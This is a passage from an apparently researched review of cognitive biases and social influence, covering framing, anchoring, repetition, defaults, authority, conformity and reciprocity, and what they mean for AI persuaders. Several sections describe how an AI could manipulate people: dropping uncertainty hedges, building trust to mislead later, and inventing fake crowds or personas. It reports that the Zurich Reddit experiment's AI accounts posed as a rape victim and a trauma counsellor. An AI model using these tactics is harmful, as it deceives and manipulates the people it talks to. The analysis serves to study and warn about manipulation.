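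The effect in the disease problem replicates, but at about half its original size. The 1981 gap between the two descriptions was 50 percentage points, and the Many Labs 1 result corresponds to a little under 30. *Many Labs 2* tested another problem from the same 1981 paper, in which people decide whether to travel to another branch of a shop to save a fixed sum. In the original, 68% would make the trip when the saving was on a cheap item and 29% when it was on an expensive one. The replication found 49% and 32%.

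Part of the framing effect may come from what people infer beyond the literal wording. The phrase "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and Mandel (2014) found that many people take it to mean at least 200. When he added the word "exactly", the framing effect disappeared. If he is right, some participants understood the two descriptions as different options, so they weren't making an error about the same one. The persuader still controls what the description leaves out and, through that, what the target is likely to infer.

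### Anchoring

People who consider a number before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate close to that number, which psychologists call the anchor. The two main explanations are that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, even though the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question.

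The Many Labs 1 version used true anchors and produced very large effects. Some participants read that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles, and others read that it is less than 6,000 miles. People don't normally mention a limit that is nowhere near the answer, so it is reasonable to take the limit as a hint. The results therefore show that a persuader can move estimates a long way with a true number, but they make that movement look more irrational than it is.

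An anchor usually has to be relevant to the question to affect people's estimates. *Many Labs 2* tested an "incidental" anchor, the model number in a phone's name, by asking people to estimate the phone's sales. Contrary to the original finding, people did not give higher estimates for phones with higher model numbers. A persuader gains more by stating the first price, the first forecast or the first estimate of a risk. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a Deceptive Design chapter, the designer Harry Brignull writes that shops commonly set an artificially high initial price so that a later discount looks like good value.

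Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and value it, varying only the asking price on the information sheet. Raising the asking price by $30,000 raised the agents' average valuation by roughly $14,000, yet few cited it as a major reason. A user who asks a chatbot what a used car or a kitchen repair should cost generally knows less about those prices than the agents knew about house prices, and the chatbot's figure is often the first one the user sees.

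### Availability and repetition

People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This works when common things are easier to remember, but fails when something else makes examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) read people lists that each named 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly said their list had more names of the sex with the more famous people.

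Another of their demonstrations has held up less well. Most of their participants thought that letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third, supposedly because people find it easier to search memory by first letter. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and found that people's estimates followed the true frequencies fairly well, although people overestimated rare cases and underestimated common ones. The names experiment is the better guide to persuasion because someone else chose the examples, as a persuader would. A chatbot that describes three vivid burglaries may lead its user to overestimate the burglary rate without lying about it.

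Repetition has a similar effect on belief. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely various statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements didn't rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

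In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues put the effect of repetition at a d of 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the comparison. Half a point on a seven-point scale is about 8 points out of 100, so repetition alone might shift belief about as much as a good persuasive conversation. The comparison is loose because the statements in these experiments are usually trivia on which people have no strong opinion. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second hearing added the most and each later one added less.

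Knowing the truth gives people little protection against the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it, even if they could name the kilt when asked directly. People seem to rely on familiarity without checking what they know. Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that asking people to judge a claim's accuracy when they first encountered it prevented the effect if they knew enough to reject the claim.

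In the illusory truth effect, repetition can make a statement seem more believable even when the listener knows that it comes from the same source each time. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a mistake about sources, as correlation neglect does. A chatbot can restate a claim in its answer, its summary and its reply to the next question without seeming repetitive.

### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

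Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is a related tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants to be true. In a classic experiment on confirmation bias, Wason (1960) told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Most guessed a rule such as "numbers going up by two" and proposed triples that fitted it, like 8, 10, 12. The true rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these triples fitted it too, and the students grew more confident in the wrong rule. Only 6 of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule.

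People who ask a chatbot for reasons to think their landlord is cheating them are conducting a similar test. A truthful answer will contain reasons on only one side. In this case the target chose the question, but a persuader can also suggest a hypothesis and let the target look for support.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the standard experiment on motivated reasoning. They showed two invented studies to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. Each side judged the study that supported its view to be better conducted and reported holding that view more strongly after reading both.

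The first of these results is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an ideal reasoner would also think worse of studies that contradict her beliefs. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a policy works, and thinks that half of all studies are sound and always right, while the rest give either answer at random. She reads a study that says the policy fails. By Bayes' rule, she should be 83% sure that the study is unsound, compared with 36% if it had agreed with her. But she should also lower her confidence in the policy from 90% to 75%, so a reader who became more confident would be making a mistake.

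Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that many experiments on politically motivated reasoning can't show whether people accept a conclusion because they want it to be true or because they already had reasons to believe it.

There is only weak evidence that people become more extreme when someone contradicts them. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020) instead measured attitudes in three large experiments and found that people on both sides of an issue moved towards the evidence. The "backfire effect" is a narrower claim, that correcting a false political belief could strengthen it. Wood and Porter (2019) tested this on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no correction that reliably produced the effect.

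Experiments with AI fit this revised picture. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had people make political decisions with help from a chatbot that leaned towards one party. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side, including those who supported the other party. Those who knew more about AI moved slightly less. So partisanship is a weaker defence against an AI persuader than older research on motivated reasoning would suggest. An AI could still benefit from telling people what they want to hear, but it seems able to persuade people who don't already agree with it.

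### Defaults and the status quo

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. People tend to keep it because they may not notice that there is a choice, changing it may take effort, and they may assume that whoever set it was recommending it. Loss aversion can add to this status quo bias, because someone who switches gives up one thing to get another and counts what they gave up as a loss.

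The most famous illustration is Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donation in European countries, which Deceptive Design recounts. Consent rates were between 4% and 28% in countries where people have to sign up as donors, and between 86% and nearly 100% in countries that presume consent unless people object. But these countries differ in other ways, and consent on paper doesn't always lead to donation. The economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, and that presumed consent often counts for little then because nobody knows what the dead person wanted.

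A randomised comparison gives firmer evidence, though about a more trivial decision. The Chilean consumer agency SERNAC showed more than 70,000 people different versions of a website's request to track them with cookies. The share who refused was 86 percentage points higher when the default was to refuse than when it was to accept. Most people probably cared little about the outcome and wanted to get past the request. Defaults probably have less effect when people have a firm preference and can easily change the setting.

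Researchers disagree about how well defaults and other nudges work. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. They found that changing the structure of a decision, such as its default, worked better than supplying information or reminders. They also noted signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies more often than unsuccessful ones. In a reply the same year, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how many unsuccessful studies were missing, and their corrected average was 0.04.

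The two figures conflict less than they seem to about any particular nudge, because an average over cafeteria layouts, tax letters and pension defaults does not describe any one of them. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work well while others do nothing or do harm. Corrections for publication bias also depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of every trial run by two American nudge units, including the failures. Nudges reported in academic journals had raised the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the units' own trials. However, the units mostly changed letters and emails, and rarely changed defaults. Published averages seem to greatly overstate what a typical nudge achieves, and defaults seem to remain one of the better-supported exceptions.

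A persuader who controls which options people see can also add a decoy, an option that makes another look like a better deal. Deceptive Design describes an experiment by Dan Ariely in which 100 students chose between a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125. Only 32 chose the print and web subscription. Another 100 students could also choose a print-only subscription for $125. None did, and 84 chose the print and web subscription. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that such decoys work mainly when people compare numbers in a table, and often fail when people see or taste the products.

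### Summaries, suggestions and shopping agents

A chatbot frames information whenever it summarises. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries by a range of language models differed in sentiment from the original text in 26% of cases. To test whether such changes affect decisions, they had 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, and readers of the originals in 52%. The university reported this as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them 62% more likely.

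The experiment measured the worst cases. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had picked summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the four models tested did this to only about 4% of Amazon reviews. Three of them made reviews sound worse about as often as better, and the fourth, a small model from Microsoft, mostly made them sound worse. Another AI model judged the sentiment, and its labels differed from customers' star ratings 8% of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. The paper also doesn't compare the models with human summarisers. On this evidence, ordinary use of these models would not have made shoppers buy much more.

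The 32-point gap also does not isolate a framing bias. A summary that turns a bad review into a good one gives readers false information, and even a perfectly rational reader who trusted it would become more likely to buy. Participants were willing to pay only 4.5% more, which suggests that the summaries changed many decisions without greatly raising how much people valued the product. To isolate framing, researchers would need to compare summaries that are equally accurate but differ in emphasis. The study's practical warning is still sound, because its misleading summaries arose by accident and an operator could have an AI write them deliberately.

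A writing assistant's suggestions resemble defaults, because accepting one takes less effort than writing a sentence, as keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. Those writers argued for the assistant's side more often, and their answers to a later survey also leaned that way. But the suggestions also contained arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ease from the effect of the arguments.

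When an AI agent shops for someone, its choice becomes the default, so its own biases matter. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents shop in a mock online store and found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether they bought it. The human shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop barely responded when a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first. A seller may therefore find it easier to steer the agent than the person who relies on it.

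### Rules that work until someone changes the setting

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that researchers are too quick to call people irrational. In his view, a heuristic is ecologically rational if it works well in the setting where people normally use it, and failure on a laboratory problem that breaks the usual connection between cue and answer is weak evidence that people are irrational. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans answered correctly, and all of the Germans did. Many of the Germans had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio, and they picked the city they recognised. That rule works because newspapers and travellers mention large cities more often.

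Similar defences exist for most of the biases above. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) found that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something true from the choice of words. A surgeon who mentions survival first may be hinting that she recommends the operation. Defaults often reflect what suits most people. Familiarity can be a fair sign of truth if true statements circulate more than false ones.

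But a persuader chooses the setting. Suppose that in ordinary life a person hears 60% of true claims more than once, but only 30% of false ones. Repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and someone who is 50% confident in a claim should become 67% confident after hearing it again. If a persuader repeats whatever helps him, whether or not it is true, the ratio falls to 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. If she keeps using her old rule, she will become too confident. The recognition rule fails in the same way once a company can buy fame for its product.

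On Gigerenzer's account, the listener reasons soundly but is mistaken about the setting, much like the shopper who took a hired adviser for a neutral one. This account fits many real cases of persuasion, and it implies that telling people who chose the options, and why, should help them more than lessons in probability. But it does not explain the behavior of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who watched a wheel produce the anchor, knew that it had nothing to do with Africa, and still gave answers that depended on it.

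## Trust in others, authority and conformity

People usually judge a claim partly by who made it and how many others accept it. On most subjects they have little else to go on, since hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Sun or run a vaccine trial. Like the recognition rule that Gigerenzer defends, these social cues are good guides until somebody produces them on purpose, and an AI system can produce most of them at almost no cost.

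### Why copying usually pays

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), used mathematical models to work out when natural selection would favour learning from others. Copying is most useful when learning by oneself is slow or dangerous, and when the world changes slowly enough that other people's habits still work. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste but leave poison that does its damage over years. A woman who skipped steps would probably conclude that they were useless, so she is safer doing what everyone else does.

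Copying the majority can be better than copying one person. Suppose five neighbours judge independently which of two mushrooms is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Someone who copies one neighbour picks the safe mushroom 60% of the time, compared with 68% for someone who copies the majority. With 25 neighbours, the majority is right 85% of the time.

Copying the most skilled person would often work better, but skill is hard to judge because even a good hunter can have a bad month. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, argue that learners instead look for people whom others already watch and listen to. They distinguish prestige, which people freely grant to someone worth learning from, from dominance, which rests on threats. Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds a film in which bystanders watched one of two adults for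 ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds of a child learning from the watched adult were more than twice the odds of learning from the ignored one.

Copying others works only if somebody has looked for themselves. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copiers in a simple model do well while they are rare and worse as they become common, because more of them copy other copiers whose information is out of date. A persuader who supplies the people to copy causes a similar failure deliberately. If one operator controls all 25 neighbours, the target learns only what the operator wants from their agreement.

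### Believing by default

In his 2014 truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, an incoherent story, a conflict with facts they know or a warning from someone else.

Levine thinks believing people by default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. When he, Kim Serota and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 Americans in 2010 how many lies they had told in the past day, about 60% reported none, and roughly 5% accounted for half of all the lies reported, though some respondents may have lied in their answers. If 95% of what a person hears is true, she can believe all of it and be right 95% of the time with no effort. But if she also believes everything said by a persuader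 who invents half his claims, she will be right about only half of them, and the conversation may feel no different to her.

People tend to trust a message that is fluent, coherent and confident and has no visible motive behind it. A human liar has to keep the story straight and may fear getting caught, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly and confidently as a true one. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from an AI, and those who saw it express uncertainty in the first person agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An operator who wants to persuade therefore has a reason to leave such hedges out.

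People aren't always suspicious enough, even when they can see a speaker's motive. In a study by Werner and colleagues, many shoppers knew that the chatbot served a seller but still didn't notice any steering. People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, but they do check messages and sources in other ways.

### Deferring to authority

Stanley Milgram (1963) told 40 men at Yale University that they were helping with a study of memory. The experimenter asked each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving along 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Twenty-six of the 40 men went up to 450 volts.

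Milgram then varied the authority behind the orders. In a run-down office building with no visible link to Yale, 48% of participants gave the maximum shock. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, about 21% did. When an apparent fellow participant gave the orders, 20% did, and when two experimenters disagreed, nobody did.

Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the experiment with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out. Most of Milgram's participants who continued past that point went on to the maximum of 450 volts. In Burger's study, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's closest version. Ethics rules kept Burger from testing how many would have reached 450 volts.

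Evidence from Milgram's archives has since weakened his account. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set replies to press reluctant people to continue. In 2020 she and her colleagues analysed an unpublished survey of the participants and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. So the 65% figure probably overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger when told to.

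Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher also dispute that the participants were simply obeying. They point out that the experimenter's only flat order, "You have no other choice", worked worst, and none of Burger's participants continued after hearing it. They think people continued because they believed in the scientific purpose and trusted the experimenter to serve it. If that is right, a persuader gains more from seeming to represent a trusted institution than from sounding commanding.

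Two studies of nurses are closer to the situation of a chatbot user, since the authority in both was only a voice on the telephone. Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown "doctor" call hospital wards and order twice the maximum dose printed on an unfamiliar drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 prepared to give it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar test with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. A claimed title therefore seems to have the most influence on people who know little about the subject and have nobody to ask, as is true of many people who consult a chatbot.

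An AI can claim a credential in one sentence. An impostor in person may need a uniform or forged papers and risks prosecution, so people have some reason to treat a title claimed in person as evidence. When anyone can type "I am a doctor" without consequences, those words are almost no evidence that the writer is a doctor.

### When the authority is a machine

Many people treat computers as experts, so an AI may not need to claim a human expert's credentials to be trusted. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, either by following its wrong advice or by missing problems it fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to flag those events responded correctly to only 59%, although their gauges were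 accurate.

Experts make this mistake too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
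| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some reliance of this kind is rational, since an adviser with a perfect record over ten cases has earned some trust. But a strategic adviser can build that trust in order to exploit it later. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review research on how people use AI advice and conclude that users check less carefully after a run of accurate answers and so miss a later error. They also report that people who feel confident in their own judgement defer less, and that a few conspicuous errors quickly destroy trust. A persuader would therefore do best to mislead only on claims the target can't check.

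Other experiments have found that people discount advice because a machine gave it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became reluctant to bet on its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people resist algorithms more for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending someone to date. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people moved about 45% of the way towards a numerical estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, but 30% when they thought the same number came from other people.

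These results are fairly consistent, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the machine make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' mostly did not. Someone discussing politics or a purchase with a chatbot seldom finds out quickly when it is wrong, so she is closer to the situation of Logg's participants, although the subjectivity of some topics makes her less likely to trust the chatbot.

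Direct tests with political messages have found little algorithm aversion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by an AI, which moved opinion by nearly 10 points whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or no one. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes Stanford research suggesting that people may give more credence to an argument from an AI if they would have ignored a human making it. Algorithm aversion therefore seems an unreliable defence, and it offers no protection against an AI that passes as a person.

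### Following the majority

In experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with several people who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The task was easy, but on 12 of the 18 rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on 36.8% of those rounds.

A small group is enough to make people conform. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that experiment participants gave wrong answers 2.8% of the time when one person opposed them, 12.8% when two did and 33.3% when three did, and that larger groups added little. Unanimity matters more than group size. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5%. The same paper describes a 1990 experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time when the majority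 belonged to their own group but only 8% when it belonged to another.

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the line task with 202 students in Bern, each facing five confederates. The students gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time. The rate fell to 25% when a correct answer earned a Swiss franc, so some students had been conforming because they lost no money by being wrong. On a political question, 72% of students said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. The average gap across five political questions was 38 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller against a neutral control, because this gap is between groups pushed in opposite directions. The students also answered aloud on questions that Franzen and Mader think they had rarely considered,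 so some may have changed their answers without changing their minds.

Psychologists distinguish normative conformity (going along with others to avoid disapproval) from informational conformity (taking other people's answers as evidence). When Asch let participants write their answers privately, conformity fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that most of the conformity was normative.

Informational conformity can be perfectly rational. Suppose a woman's own eyes make her 95% sure that the answer is line A and not line B, and she thinks other people are right 90% of the time. Three people who judged separately all say B. Each has a likelihood ratio of 9, so her odds on B change as follows:

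1/19 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 729/19, or 97%

Suppose someone choosing between A and B gives B a 5% chance of being right, and then three sources tell her the answer is B. Each source is nine times as likely to say B if B is right as if A is. If the three judged independently, B now has a 97% chance, and she should switch to it. If two of them merely repeated what the first one said, only one factor of 9 counts, and B has a 32% chance. If one operator controls all three and would have had them say B regardless, the chance stays at 5%. Because she can't see which of these situations she is in, she might end up at 97% even without correlation neglect, the error of treating related sources as independent.

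Creating a false majority used to take a lot of labor. Franzen and Mader needed seven assistants to pressure one student at a time. A language model can write for four more usernames by generating a little extra text, and it can give each one an age, a hometown and a political party that match the target's.

### Groups of machines

It is less clear that people conform to a group they know is artificial. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) cites research in which people conformed more to human majorities than to virtual agents. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two versions of Asch's experiment with robots, only one of which found significant conformity. It also describes a study in which children went along with a group of robots while adults tended to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) suggests that differences in the task partly explain these mixed results. People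 conform less to robots than to humans when judging something they can see for themselves, but more readily when the answer is uncertain, as in guessing someone's emotions. That pattern points to informational conformity, since people have little reason to fear a robot's disapproval.

Several chatbots may be more persuasive than one, even when the arguments are the same. Song and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents and kept the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. The study was small, but it is fairly direct evidence that the number of agents can influence people by itself. The participants knew they were talking to machines, all running on the same system, so they had little reason to treat the agents' opinions as independent.

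*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch et al., 2026) compared conformity to a human majority with conformity to a single AI. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas in which one death would save several others. Some first heard six confederates on a video call give matching answers. Others first heard a synthetic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI, give its choice either alone or with a sentence or two of justification. On an index where a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 after hearing the human majority, 1.23 after the AI with reasons and 1.56 after the AI without reasons.

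A single adviser that gave reasons thus had nearly as much influence as a unanimous group, and the reasons seem to explain much of that influence. But the human confederates gave no reasons, so the two conditions aren't directly comparable, and a phrase such as "the principle of double effect" may impress people who don't weigh it. Venerina and colleagues also describe their index in a puzzling way. They say it measures distance from the control group's typical answers, yet they treat closeness to those answers as conformity, even though the advisers contradicted those answers. The result needs a clearer replication.

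### Fake crowds and invented people

A persuader can hide that its personas are artificial so that people don't give their opinions less weight for coming from a machine. Even a small false sign of approval can influence other people. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on a news site a single fake upvote, and their final scores averaged 25% higher. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. An operator can also have one persona pretend to be persuaded by another. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites an experiment in which people who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed their own liking of the topic more than people the robot addressed directly.

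It is easier to create a fake crowd than to get people to notice it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) mentions reports of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and create fake personas but drew little attention. On an open platform, real users can also disagree with the fake crowd, as the ally did in Asch's experiments. Private conversations and small groups lack that protection, since the operator may control every other voice the target hears.

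### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI personas on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". The unpublished draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament. To appear human, the account waited around 15 minutes before posting it.

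The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply, and compared the results with those of ordinary users:

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

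The apparently enormous gap between AI and humans did not come from a randomised comparison. The human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick line, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The draft's comparison with experienced users who had earned many deltas partly addresses this, and the two stronger versions of the AI still ranked above about 96% of them. More seriously, the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, keeping only 478 of the 1,061. If posts whose authors stayed unconvinced were more likely to disappear, the AI's success rates are too high. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls among the users. A delta is also a public courtesy, not only a report of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

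The personal details made almost no difference. The gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is well within the margin of error.

Many of the AI-generated replies contained false claims about who was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9% of them, the writer claimed some identity in the first person. The comments appealed to personal experience (64.7%) and outside sources such as laws or research (74.8%) far more often than to credentials such as a degree or professional training (3.9%).

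Jaidka and Ahmed found that authority claims were much more common in the AI's replies than in earlier samples of human replies, but those samples came from other threads. They did not test whether replies with a false identity earned more deltas. The Zurich team did not run a version in which the AI could argue but not invent a life story, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the personas. A reader who believes a supposed survivor's testimony is not necessarily reasoning badly, since real testimony would be evidence.

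According to the draft, no user ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. That fits truth-default theory, but the forum's rules discourage users from accusing one another of bad faith, so some may have suspected it without saying so.

The participants never consented, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the study only after finishing it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the study's importance justified breaking the rules. The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a spokeswoman told NBC Miami that the committee had considered it "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team, without binding force, to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. Pursuit reports that the team had approval for arguments based on values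 and switched to personalised replies without asking again.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers must inform participants of risks even when those are low. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, promised not to publish the results or use the data again.

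The Zurich team's claim that it had to deceive people is only partly convincing. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions without deceiving anybody, and the moderators say they welcome researchers who ask first. The team needed deception only to learn how people respond to a persona they believe is real, which an offline test can't show, but its design did not answer that question.

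## Reciprocity, liking, attachment and flattery

The instincts to copy and defer to others help people learn from a group, and other social instincts help them stay in it. People return favours, stand by what they have said, do more for those they like and are slow to end relationships. A persuader can trigger any of these habits without giving the target a reason to believe a claim, and a chatbot that talks to the same person every day has many chances to do so.

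### What these instincts are for

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how natural selection could favour helping someone unrelated. In his example, a drowning man has a 50% chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescue attempt has a 5% chance of killing both men and otherwise saves the drowning man. The rescuer gains nothing if the two never meet again, but if the other man would one day do the same for him, each has exchanged a 50% chance of dying for a chance of about 10% over the two rescues. The exchange breaks down when people accept help and never repay it, so Trivers argued that selection also favoured gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats.

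Consistency protects a person's reputation. Others can make plans that rely on someone who keeps her word, and they look to replace a partner who changes her position whenever it suits her.

In *The Need to Belong* (1995), the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary reviewed evidence that people form bonds easily and resist breaking them, even when a bond has no practical use. Members of short training courses, for example, know that their group will dissolve, yet promise to stay in touch. Our ancestors depended on their group for food and protection, so those who let relationships lapse easily probably left fewer descendants.

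### Favours, commitments and liking

Dennis Regan (1971) tested reciprocity on students at Stanford. During a break, a student secretly working for Regan brought some participants a Coke. He later asked all the participants to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received a drink bought about twice as many as those who had not. How much they liked him made little difference once he had done them the favour, so they seem to have bought the tickets out of obligation.

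The economist Armin Falk found a similar effect outside the laboratory. A charity sent about 10,000 letters asking people in the Zurich area for donations, and Falk randomised whether each letter contained no gift, one postcard or four postcards. One postcard raised the number of donations by 17%, and four raised it by 75%. Such effects can fade quickly. When Uri Gneezy and John List (2006) gave temporary workers a surprise pay rise, the workers put in extra effort only for the first few hours.

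The foot-in-the-door technique relies on commitment, using a small request to prepare people for a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns, and 17% agreed. They first asked another group to display a three-inch sign, which nearly everyone accepted. When they asked this group to put up the big sign two weeks later, 76% agreed. People may conclude from their first response that they are the kind of person who supports the cause, or they may want to appear consistent.

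The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that people refuse it, then follows with a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% said yes. When they first asked for two hours of unpaid counselling every week for two years, and then for the zoo trip, half of the students agreed to the trip. The technique failed when a different person made the second request, which suggests that the students were repaying a concession.

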